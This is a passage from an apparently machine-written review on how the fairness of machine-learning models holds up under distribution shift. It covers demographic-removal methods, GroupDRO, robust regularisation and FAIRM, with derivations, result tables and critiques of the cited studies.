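| Correlation, reversed stereotypes | −0.62 | −0.80 | 0.87 |

(The table omits a fourth model, Mistral 7B, because its published results for the question are identical to those of Llama 3 8B, probably by mistake.)

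The pattern of bias carried over almost perfectly, but its size changed. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half while the correlation stayed at 0.94. Neither debiasing prompt worked consistently across models. A strong negative correlation means the bias has reversed direction rather than disappeared. In a separate test with questions about other attributes, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, but in some cases as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

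The size of the bias also depends on the mix of sentences. When asked the question, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7 points on ambiguous sentences, where either occupation could be right, and 7.3 points on unambiguous ones. The test uses equal numbers of each. If 10% of the sentences were ambiguous, the average would be about 11 points, and if 90% were, it would be about 45.

Changing the template around a test item can have a similar effect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Changing the template moved one model's overall stereotype score from −0.173 to 0.025, but the separate scores for gender, profession and race kept the same sign wherever they differed from zero.

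A reduction in bias may also depend on how researchers measure it. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences, with 660 pairs for women and men and 1,980 for different ages. Islam scored each message with an index based on words expressing agency, certainty and commands. Simple word edits cut the average difference in score between messages for women and men from 0.727 to 0.309. But two language models not involved in the editing rated the edited pairs as more different in tone and framing than the originals, by 0.05 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 3. The same happened for age, and with two other ways of reducing the difference in scores.

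In another experiment, Islam had one language model select edits that it rated as reducing the differences in framing. The two independent models also rated the differences as smaller on average, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 on the same scale, and one of the eight comparisons was too uncertain to show an improvement. These experiments test whether a reduction carries over to other measures and evaluators, but not whether it carries over to other populations.

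### Where direct evidence is missing

In the face detectors and language models, as in many of the chest X-ray models, rankings and the direction of a bias changed less across settings than the size of a gap. A test in one setting may therefore show which group is likely to fare worse elsewhere, but not by how much.

The evidence is weakest for language models, because these studies vary the prompts, measures and evaluators, but not the people. A more direct test would give a model the same task in two countries, such as screening job applications, and use decisions known to be correct to measure its errors for each group. The census and hospital records come only from the US, and the most detailed results on them come from trees and linear models. The evidence on face detectors comes mainly from one shift between image collections. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a set of face images from several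 visual domains with labels for 15 attributes, could support more such tests.

None of these studies checked whether a model recognised the state, hospital or video collection that an example came from and used it as a shortcut. The evidence that pooled data can cause unequal errors in this way comes mostly from medical images.

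## Should demographic information be removed from what a network learns?

Many researchers have tried to remove demographic information from a network's representations so that the network cannot use group membership as a shortcut. One such method had the smallest average fairness gap in the external tests of the Boston chest X-ray networks. However, Parikh and colleagues argue that removing the information completely can create new unfairness, because a person's group and outcome are often genuinely related.

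### Two ways to remove group information

Most removal methods add a penalty to the training objective. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, write the general form as

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{group}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labels, $L_{\text{group}}$ grows with the amount of group information in the representation, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of removal.

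Adversarial removal uses a second network, the adversary, to measure the penalty. Training repeats these steps on many batches of images:

1. The main network computes a representation of each image and predicts the disease from it.
2. The adversary predicts each patient's group from the same representations, and its weights change so that it predicts better.
3. The main network's weights change so that its own disease predictions get better and the adversary's group predictions get worse.

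A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) can be trained to learn a representation from which an adversary cannot predict demographic group. Even if the adversary ends up no better than chance, a different classifier may still be able to predict the group from the same representation.

Removing all information about the group would also remove some information about the diagnosis. Suppose 31% of men and 6% of women have a disease, in a data set with equally many of each. Someone who knew only the diagnoses, and guessed "man" for the sick and "woman" for the healthy, would be right 62.5% of the time. DANN penalises the main network even when its adversary predicts sex only from the diagnosis in this way. Its class-conditional form, CDANN, also gives the adversary the true diagnosis, so it penalises the main network only for encoding differences between men and women with the same diagnosis.

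Distribution matching directly computes a distance between the groups' representations, so it needs no adversary. A common choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) defines as the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. With a rich enough family, the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Matching simple averages isn't enough. When Parikh and colleagues strongly penalised differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same label, the averages became equal, but the equalized odds gap did not shrink because the groups' scores were still spread out differently.

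### Alike overall, or alike within each label

Marginal invariance means that representations have the same distribution in both groups:

$$P(z \mid G=A) = P(z \mid G=B)$$

Class-conditional invariance means that they have the same distribution among people with the same label:

$$P(z \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(z \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

DANN aims for marginal invariance and CDANN for class-conditional invariance, while distribution matching can aim for either.

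Marginal invariance means that representations have the same distribution in both groups, and it implies demographic parity. The network's decision depends only on the representation, and everyone has the same threshold, so the same set of representations leads to a flag in both groups. A group's positive rate is the probability that a member's representation falls in this set, which marginal invariance makes equal across the groups.

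The same argument, applied separately to sick and healthy people, shows that class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. The reverse implications don't hold, because two groups can have equal rates at one threshold even if their representations differ.

When base rates differ, a network that achieves both kinds of invariance is useless, as Matsui Smola and Smola prove. Class-conditional invariance means that sick people have one distribution of representations, $P_1$, and healthy people another, $P_0$, whatever their group. A group with base rate $p$ then has the overall distribution $p\,P_1 + (1-p)\,P_0$. If this is also the same for both groups, then

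$$(p_A - p_B)(P_1 - P_0) = 0$$

so with different base rates $P_1$ must equal $P_0$, and the representation cannot distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

### What invariance costs

Marginal invariance alone already costs accuracy when base rates differ. If a network flags a share $q$ of a group with base rate $p$, it must make mistakes on at least $|q-p|$ of the group, because without mistakes the two shares would be equal. Demographic parity forces $q$ to be the same in both groups, so the error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ satisfy

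$$e_A + e_B \;\ge\; |q-p_A| + |q-p_B| \;\ge\; |p_A-p_B|$$

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on error when a network's representation carries no demographic information. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that at least one group must then have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates.

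Suppose a disease affects 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, and X-rays show it perfectly. An unconstrained network could diagnose everyone correctly. Under demographic parity, its highest possible accuracy depends on how many people it flags in each group.

| Flagged in each group | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 missed cases | None | 30% |
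| 250 | 150 missed cases | 150 false alarms | 30% |
| 400 | None | 300 false alarms | 30% |

The sum of the two groups' error rates never falls below 30%, and all of the error can fall on one group. If the network flags 250 people in each group, it finds 62.5% of the sick people in group A and all of them in group B, which badly violates equalized odds. If the disease looks the same in both groups, the network also has to recognise a patient's group to flag equal numbers, because any rule that detected disease and ignored group would flag more people in group A. Removing demographic information can therefore cause the network to treat two patients with similar X-rays differently because of their group.

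Partial removal has a smaller cost. For yes-or-no decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola's general result becomes

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; \frac{\text{parity gap} + \text{equalized odds gap}}{|p_A - p_B|}$$

in each group, where the equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. In the earlier example where the base rate rose to 50% in one group and stayed at 20% in the other, the network had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The two gaps must then add up to at least 0.3 × 70 = 21 percentage points. That network was exactly at the limit, with a parity gap of 21 points and no equalized odds gap.

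Class-conditional invariance allows a perfect classifier, so it avoids the lower bound on errors. But when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, it conflicts with calibration by group. It can also hide differences in severity. If sick people in group B tend to have more advanced disease, the network must represent some advanced cases in group B like milder cases in group A.

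### Seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert. Their main method was fair normalizing flows, which estimates how common each representation is in each group and penalises differences. To make base rates more unequal, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. After this deletion, 6% of the women and 31% of the men in the training data from Adult, a collection of US census records, earned more than $50,000.

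The table shows the results with the strongest removal. A gap of 0.40 means 40 percentage points.

| Task | Parity gap: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional | Equalized odds gap: ordinary | Marginal | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
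| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On Adult, marginal removal nearly eliminated the parity gap but widened the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Class-conditional removal cut the equalized odds gap to 0.08. The AUROC was 0.89 with ordinary training, 0.79 with marginal removal and 0.86 with class-conditional removal. Across the tabular tasks, marginal removal reduced the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19, and class-conditional removal by at most 0.03.

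The figure of 0.08 is less certain than the others, because an appendix table with results for each training run lists equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for class-conditional removal on Adult. The appendix table's other figures for this method also differ from the main results, so the two tables may describe different settings. Communities & Crime, the one task where class-conditional removal widened the gap, has only 400 test cases.

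Marginal removal narrowed, rather than widened, the equalized odds gap for COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The results for fluid in the lungs at different strengths of removal suggest why. In the table below, the sex AUROC shows how well a separate classifier could predict sex from the representation. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score was from the true rate.

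| Marginal removal, $\gamma$ | Disease AUROC | Sex AUROC | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.048 | 0.101 |

The equalized odds gap was smallest at the middle removal strength. As with hospitals A and B, an ordinary network probably finds more disease and raises more false alarms in the group with the higher base rate, here men. Removal lowers men's scores relative to women's until the error rates are nearly equal, and stronger removal then creates the opposite imbalance. This fits the calibration results, in which the strongest removal left scores too high for women and too low for men. The sex AUROC hardly changed between the last two rows while the equalized odds gap more than doubled, so the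 amount of demographic encoding is a poor guide to fairness here.

Both X-ray tasks used the same altered base rates in training and testing, so they don't show what happens at a new hospital. In a separate experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained networks on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones, keeping the distribution of inputs the same within each combination of label and group. With marginal removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional removal, the equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after), but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. This agrees with the earlier result that a prevalence shift preserves equalized odds but generally not demographic parity.

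### Traces that remain

None of these methods removed all information about the group while keeping the network useful. After the strongest marginal removal, classifiers could still predict the group with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. DANN and CDANN removed much less. Parikh and colleagues tried them on X-rays with eight strengths and five random starts, and classifiers still identified sex with an AUROC of about 0.95.

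Some methods only appear to remove demographic information. In a smaller exploratory test on X-rays, linear classifiers performed close to chance at predicting sex after one method was applied, but nonlinear ones reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. The logistic regression used to measure encoding in the Boston networks is also linear, so some networks with low scores may still encode the information nonlinearly. Other methods in the exploratory test, including some that matched distributions, removed nearly all of the information but made disease predictions less accurate.

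Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason why removal is difficult. If a network gives every distinct input a distinct representation, the representation still contains everything that the input revealed about the group. They prove this for networks without randomness whose layers use certain smooth functions, such as the sigmoid. The theorem doesn't cover networks that use randomness, coarse rounding, or the ReLU function common in image networks. It also doesn't show that the information would be easy to extract, so they tested eight removal methods on six data sets, with about 225,000 model fits, using an automated search for classifiers that could recover the group. They conclude that methods without randomness or rounding have serious trouble removing sensitive information, even when their representations look fair at first.

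### Why did removal help at other hospitals?

Yang and colleagues see demographic information as a shortcut. A network that learned in Boston to label young patients healthy more readily may miss disease in them at any hospital where it can recognise age. A network that encodes less about age should have a smaller gap in errors between age groups everywhere, whereas one whose errors happen to balance in Boston may lose that balance elsewhere. But they don't recommend removing demographic information in every case. They write that when a demographic variable directly affects a disease, as sex does for breast cancer, the network's reliance on it should match its true causal effect.

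Parikh and colleagues suggest that removal helped in earlier studies because it was incomplete. The ordinary networks in their experiments encoded more demographic information than accurate prediction required. On Adult, a classifier could predict sex from the ordinary network's representations with an AUROC of 0.93, whereas the true labels alone would give about 0.625. A mild penalty may reduce this excess and act as regularisation, discouraging the network from fitting accidental patterns, whereas complete removal would also discard useful information. The DANN results fit this explanation, as does the finding that the equalized odds gap was best at a middle strength, but neither result was measured on data from a new hospital.

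The two sets of findings are compatible if the benefit of removing demographic information depends on a distribution shift. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and deployment distributions are the same. If group-related features help predict the label in training, they help just as much in deployment, and removing them loses information. If they don't help, an ideal network would already ignore them. Real networks don't always ignore such features, as the excess encoding shows, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from regularisation.

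Jones and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that removes demographic information, in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When the training and test data matched, removal did not clearly improve accuracy for either group in any of the 11 combinations of data set and demographic attribute. They then dropped cases, corrupted images or corrupted labels for one group in the training data, and tested the networks on unaltered data. Removal helped the disadvantaged group only when the images were corrupted and the groups were easy to tell apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both.

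Dropping cases changes a group's base rate, so the lack of benefit there is evidence against the shortcut explanation, at least where shortcuts come from base rates. The evidence is not strong, because Jones and colleagues treated the unaltered data as unbiased. Base rates also differ between groups in real collections, as the Boston patients show, and removing group information can then reduce accuracy even if it also removes a shortcut.

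Removing some demographic information can narrow the gaps between groups when the training and test patients come from the same hospital. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used a projection to remove only the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could read from the representations of large pretrained models. On CheXpert, this reduced the gaps between age groups in how often sick patients were labelled healthy. They fitted the projection partly on the test patients, which a hospital could not do with future patients.

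An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how useful the shortcut is during training. Researchers would draw two equally large training sets from one hospital, one in which disease is more common among older patients and one in which it is equally common at every age. On each set, they would train ordinary networks and networks with marginal or class-conditional removal of age, ranging from very weak removal to removal so strong that even nonlinear classifiers could not recover age. They would then test all the networks on the same patients at several other hospitals, with each network's threshold fixed in advance.

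If removal works by blocking a shortcut based on disease rates, it should narrow the gaps at the new hospitals much more for networks trained on the first set than for those trained on the second, where age offers no such shortcut. If it works mainly as regularisation, it should help both groups about equally. Under the other part of Parikh and colleagues' explanation, the benefit at new hospitals should peak with partial removal and decline as removal becomes complete. Comparing the range of removal strengths would test this.

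## Can a network be trained to stay fair in populations it has never seen?

Developers often have to finish a network before they know which hospitals will use it. One way to prepare is to remove demographic information. Other training methods keep that information and change the training objective to target the loss of the worst-off group, shifts in each group's scores, the sensitivity of each group's errors, or the patterns that hold across several hospitals. None of these methods needs data from the new population, so each relies on an assumption about how that population will differ from the old one.

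### New mixtures of known groups

Sagawa and colleagues, who ran the hair-colour experiments on CelebA, used them to test group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO). Instead of the average loss over all examples, GroupDRO minimises the average loss on whichever subset has the highest one. If $L_s(\theta)$ is the loss on subset $s$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_s L_s(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_s q_s L_s(\theta)$$

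where the weights $q_s$ are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest loss. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the loss on each subset in a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each subset's weight by $e^{\eta L_s}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Change the network to reduce the weighted loss.

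For example, if two subsets have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight of the second from 50% to 52.5%. The weight keeps growing until the network improves on that subset.

On CelebA, GroupDRO with standard settings did no better than ordinary training on the worst combination of sex and hair colour, where both reached 41.1% accuracy. Both networks had fitted nearly every training example, so all the losses were close to zero and GroupDRO's group weights made almost no difference. With a heavy penalty on large network parameters, GroupDRO reached 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. Its overall accuracy was about 2 points lower.

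As with worst-group accuracy, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low loss on any new mixture of the listed subsets, because each mixture is one choice of $q$, but the guarantee fails if the images within a subset change. In the hospital example, the network missed more disease in group B on images from a new X-ray machine. GroupDRO will give those images more weight if the developer records the machine and lists "sick, group B, new machine" as a subset. But if the hospital buys the machine after training, the objective does not include the loss on its images, and no choice of $q$ can reproduce them.

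GroupDRO doesn't aim to close the gap between groups. A group with unreliable labels can receive most of the training weight without improving, while the network gets worse for the other groups.

### Fairness that holds only on the training examples

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness overfitting as the expected fairness gap on new examples minus the gap on the training examples. Both sets come from the same distribution, as the CelebA photographs did, so distribution shift does not cause the difference.

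One experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, with sex as the group. Ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness all overfitted, in that the gap between men and women was larger on new examples than on training examples, especially when there were few training examples. Some of the fairness methods made this difference slightly smaller than ordinary training did, while others made it larger, sometimes twice as large. A method with a larger difference is not necessarily worse, because its gap on new examples may still be smaller.

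Laakom and colleagues also prove upper limits on this overfitting. For demographic parity, the limit depends on how much the trained network reveals about its training inputs and on the sizes of the two groups, through the factor

$$\frac{1}{n_A+2} + \frac{1}{n_B+2}$$

With 1,000 training cases, this factor is 0.004 if the groups are equally large and 0.020 if one group has only 50 members, which makes the limit about five times as high.

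This matters when a gap appears at a new hospital, because the increase has two parts:

$$\text{new gap} - \text{training gap} = (\text{held-out gap} - \text{training gap}) + (\text{new gap} - \text{held-out gap})$$

The held-out gap is measured on patients from the training hospital who were not in the training data. A developer can measure the part due to overfitting before deployment, and only the rest can be due to the new population.

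### Limiting how far each group's scores can move

*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, the source of the results on moving networks from Michigan to California, proposes robust fairness regularisation. The method starts from a bound on the demographic parity gap, measured as the difference between two groups' average scores. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be those averages in training and $s'_A$ and $s'_B$ the averages in deployment. By the earlier identity, the new gap equals the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes. Because the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes,

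$$|s'_A - s'_B| \;\le\; |s_A - s_B| + |s'_A - s_A| + |s'_B - s_B|$$

The new gap is therefore at most the old gap plus the size of each group's change in average score. If the network treats the groups equally in training and neither average changes, it will treat them equally in deployment. The bound ignores the direction of the changes, so it can be much larger than the actual gap. If the old gap is 2 points and both averages rise by 10, the new gap is still 2 points, but the bound is 22.

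The developer can measure the old gap but not the two changes, which depend on unseen people. The method replaces them with the largest change that a small adjustment to the network's own weights could cause:

$$R_g = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_g[f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f_\theta(x)] \right\}$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the score, $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group $g$ in the training data, and $\rho$ is the size of the adjustment. The full objective is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the training gap, $R_A$ and $R_B$. Each update takes four steps:

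1. For each group, find the change in the weights that raises its average score fastest.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction.
3. Compute the gradient of the group's average score at the moved weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this gradient and the gradients of the other two terms.

The argument for using changes to the weights as a stand-in for a distribution shift has two steps. The first, which is exact, is that any shift can be described as moving the training examples until they match the new distribution. The second is that moving the examples changes the network's average loss, and some change to the weights would change the average loss on the original examples by the same amount.

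That second stage is only approximate, because the proof assumes a small shift and keeps only the first-order terms. The proof also requires the average loss to change with the weights, which according to the paper is easy to satisfy for models that are not well trained. But at the end of successful training, small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. Even where the equivalence holds, it matches only the average loss, so the adjusted network may still make quite different decisions from those the original would make on the new population.

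The printed training formula raises another doubt. The gradient of $R_g$ should subtract the gradient of the average score at the original weights, but the formula omits this term. Taken literally, the formula would also push both groups' scores in the same direction. That could narrow the parity gap by itself, since a network that flags everyone or no one has no such gap.

The main tests used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table gives the parity gap between women and men in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

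| Training and test data | Ordinary training | Penalty on the gap | Adversary | Robust regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, no shift | 3.8 (78.6%) | 2.7 (77.8%) | 2.1 (75.9%) | 1.9 (77.6%) |
| 2016 to 2018 | 3.3 (77.8%) | 2.1 (77.7%) | 2.4 (75.9%) | 1.4 (77.5%) |
| Michigan to California | 5.2 (75.6%) | 2.9 (75.5%) | 1.0 (73.4%) | 1.4 (74.6%) |

Robust regularisation had a smaller gap than the plain penalty even without shift, so part of its advantage is unrelated to robustness. The advantage grew with the move between states, from a 29% smaller gap on the random split to a 53% smaller gap in California. Training against an adversary that predicted a person's sex from the score gave an even smaller gap in California, but lower accuracy. In a second task, predicting employment, every method had a gap of about 1 point or less, which left little to improve.

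Artificial shifts in an older census data set show where the first-order approximation may fail. Under the mildest shift, the gap was 0.4 points with robust regularisation and 0.8 with the adversary. Under the strongest, it was 1.8 with robust regularisation and 1.3 with the adversary, a reversal the paper attributes to the approximation. A larger $\rho$ does not solve this, because it did not always make the network fairer. The paper also acknowledges that a developer cannot find the best settings without data from the new population.

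### Making errors equally sensitive

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, compare how quickly performance deteriorates in each group. Two groups can have the same loss in training while a small disturbance raises it much more in one of them. The researchers measure this sensitivity by the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes around the trained network. Their method, curvature matching, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

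1. Estimate the curvature at each training example by shifting the example slightly and measuring how much the gradient changes.
2. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' curvatures, the same distance that other methods use to match representations.
3. Update the network to reduce this distance along with its prediction errors, while making it harder for an adversary to recognise the group.

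If both groups have equal curvature, an equal disturbance should harm them about equally. The method therefore assumes that both groups will face an equal disturbance. If a new scanner reaches group B's clinic years before group A's, equal curvature won't keep the error rates equal.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on census data from before 1996 and tested them on data from 2015. They added the gap in false-positive rates between women and men to the gap in false-negative rates. With ordinary training, this sum was 15.5 points on the old data and 14.7 on the new. It rose from 5.9 to 10.2 with an adversary alone, and from 4.8 to 8.2 with curvature matching. (Another table in the paper gives 12.4 instead of 10.2.) Using the 10.2 figure, the sum on the 2015 data was 2 points lower with curvature matching than with an adversary alone, but it was already 1.1 points lower on the old data.

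The researchers also trained networks on young faces from CelebA to recognise sex, and compared people labelled "chubby" with others. On older faces, the sum of the gaps was 33.3 points with curvature matching and 40.5 with ordinary training. On the young faces, curvature matching reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 80.3%. Each test set had only 1,000 images.

### What several training hospitals add

A developer with data from several hospitals can observe some real shifts between them and look for patterns that hold at every hospital, rather than having to imagine the shift using data from only one.

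Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, look for such patterns in the network's representations. Their method learns to translate images from one training hospital into counterparts from another, for patients of the same group with the same diagnosis. It then penalises differences between the representations of an image and its counterpart. The aim is for the distribution

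$$P(z \mid Y=y, G=g)$$

to be the same at every hospital. This is the earlier condition for the equalized odds gap to carry over, applied to the representation $z$ instead of the image, and the next hospital has to meet it too. The images may carry a scanner's marks as long as the representations don't, and base rates may differ.

Pham and colleagues also bound the gap at a new hospital. The bound is the sum of the average gap in training, the differences among the training hospitals, and the distance from the new hospital to the nearest of them. Training can reduce the first two, but no one can measure the third without data from the new hospital.

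Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, select patterns that are stable across sources before fitting a model. They developed the algorithm for linear models, with networks left as a possible extension:

1. For each feature, measure how much its average product with the outcome differs between sources, and discard the features that differ by more than chance would explain.
2. Group the remaining features into sets whose products with one another are also stable.
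3. Fit a model to each set, and keep the one with the lowest error on separate cases from the same sources.

A "source" here can be a hospital or a demographic group. Li and Zhang prove that the ideal version is calibrated in every source, including unseen ones, if the training sources are diverse enough, meaning that any feature that is unstable anywhere already varies detectably among them.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much this condition matters. The researchers put a frame around each image and made its shade match the digit in a chosen share of cases, so a model could use the frame as a shortcut. Each model learned from two sources. The table shows the test error when the frame matched the digit in 80%, 50% or 20% of images. "Maximin", which Li and Zhang liken to GroupDRO, minimises the loss on the worst source.

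| Frame matches in the two training sources | Method | Error at 80% | Error at 50% | Error at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (digits 1 and 7) | Ordinary | 1.16% | 1.25% | 1.53% |
| | FAIRM | 1.16% | 1.25% | 1.48% |
| | Maximin | 1.11% | 1.66% | 2.36% |
| 90% and 40% (digits 0 and 6) | Ordinary | 0.72% | 0.98% | 1.19% |
| | FAIRM | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| | Maximin | 1.14% | 1.08% | 1.03% |

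When the frame predicted the same digit in both sources, FAIRM still relied partly on the shortcut and did hardly better than ordinary training. When the prediction reversed in one source, FAIRM did not use the frame at all, and its error was the same everywhere. Where the shortcut still worked, however, ordinary training was more accurate at 80%.

Maximin's results fit the argument about mixtures. In the first task, any mixture of the two sources has matching frames in 60–90% of images. Maximin had the lowest error on the 80% test, which lies within this range. It had the highest error on the 50% and 20% tests, which lie outside it, because the frame had helped on both training sources. All of these differences are small and were measured on digits rather than people.

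In a simulation with 4 to 12 sources of 100 cases each, FAIRM's worst error fell as the number of sources grew. Adding sources increased both the variety and the amount of data, so the simulation doesn't separate their effects.

FAIRM has a further weakness in medicine, where base rates differ. In the example of hospitals A and B, half of the sick patients at each hospital have a clear shadow on their X-rays. But 40% of patients are sick at A and 10% at B, so the average product of "clear shadow" and "sick" is 0.20 at A and 0.05 at B. FAIRM would discard this genuine sign of disease as unstable. Li and Zhang list an equal average outcome in every source as one of the conditions for their method to have a solution.

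Agreement among training hospitals can also mislead. Suppose that at two hospitals, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain when the X-ray is taken. The drain predicts the diagnosis equally well at both, so a network that relies on it passes every test of stability. At a third hospital that X-rays patients before treatment, the drain is absent and the network misses the disease. Adding more training hospitals would reveal the problem only if at least one of them had a different routine.

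Some methods try to create the variety that the training data lacks. *FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates each image into its content, its style and the part that reflects the sensitive attribute, then generates training images with the same content but a different style and sensitive part. It assumes that images with the same content have the same chance of each label in every source, so new labelling rules or a prevalence shift would violate this assumption. FEED also prepares the network to adapt to a new source from a few examples, so it is not meant to work without any data from that source.

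### Limits that training cannot remove

A new population can also be harder to serve equally. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, describes this limit using the ratio of two groups' error rates instead of their difference. Suppose group B makes up a share $p_B$ of patients and no decision rule can reduce its error rate below $m_B$. If group A's error rate is $r$ times group B's, the overall error rate is at least

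$$m_B \left[\, p_B + (1-p_B)\, r \,\right]$$

Than's theorem is a slightly weaker form of this inequality. Suppose that group B makes up 20% of patients, that its images are so blurred that 10% of decisions must be wrong, and that group A's error rate could be as low as 2%. The lowest overall error rate is then 3.6%, with $r = 0.2$. Equal error rates require $r = 1$, which raises group A's error rate and the overall rate to at least 10% without benefiting anyone in group B.

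The value of $m_B$ depends on the population. If a new hospital has worse cameras at the clinics that serve group B, $m_B$ rises there, however the developer trained the model. Retraining on the same inputs would not fix this, but better images would help. The same inequality applies when the data are good but the chosen type of model is too simple for group B, in which case a more flexible model could help.

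Than's second theorem, about learning from a limited number of examples, supports less than the paper concludes. For any learning method, there is a noise-free population where the expected ratio of error rates is at least 1/4. But equal error rates have a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound, so the theorem doesn't imply a gap between groups. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the inequality behind that conclusion limits the worst-case accuracy of every learning method, including those that ignore fairness. The variance that Chen, Johansson and Sontag measured is a stronger reason to expect larger errors in small groups.

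### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

*Face4FairShifts* is a demanding test with 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained each model on three styles and tested it on the fourth. They repeated this with each style held out in turn and averaged the results.

GroupDRO did much worse than ordinary training. It recognised a person's sex with 55.8% accuracy, not far above chance, compared with 79.0% for ordinary training. GroupDRO was about as accurate as ordinary training at recognising elderly people (88.2% and 88.0%), but its F1 score was 3.8, compared with 25.7, so it found hardly any of them. These tests did not measure fairness.

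Another experiment measured fairness gaps for six methods designed to stay fair on unseen sources, but did not compare them with ordinary training. The methods recognised elderly people with 74.6% to 82.3% accuracy, and their parity gaps between women and men ranged from 12.5 to about 15 points. The method from Pham and colleagues was 81.4% accurate, with a gap of 13.3 points. GroupDRO's results imply that about 88% of the faces are not elderly. If both experiments used the same labels, a useless model that always answered "not elderly" would be more accurate than all six methods and have no parity gap. Accuracy and parity together are therefore not enough to judge these methods.

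GroupDRO's near-chance result for sex may reflect poor settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who built the software used for that test, found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that carefully implemented ordinary training was as accurate on unseen sources as the specialised methods. They did not study fairness, but *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compares the fairness of eleven training methods on nine medical imaging data sets. The methods for reducing bias were not significantly fairer than ordinary training on either familiar or external data. The rule for choosing the final model made a larger difference.

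The way researchers choose settings can also favour a new method. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of curvature matching that best balanced accuracy and fairness on crime data with added noise, the kind of shift they used for testing. A developer with no data from the new population couldn't do this. The choice of settings had a large effect. On the same noisy data, reducing the adversary's strength to a tenth raised the sum of the error-rate gaps from 28.7 to 66.5 points.

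In the Boston chest X-ray study, which tuned every method equally, adversarial removal had only a modest advantage over ordinary training when the models were tested at other hospitals. This is compatible with *MEDFAIR*'s results if the benefit is real but small. The larger improvements reported for robust regularisation and curvature matching come from the papers that introduced them, and both methods were tested mainly on census records and small networks.

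## What can be done when something is known about the new population?

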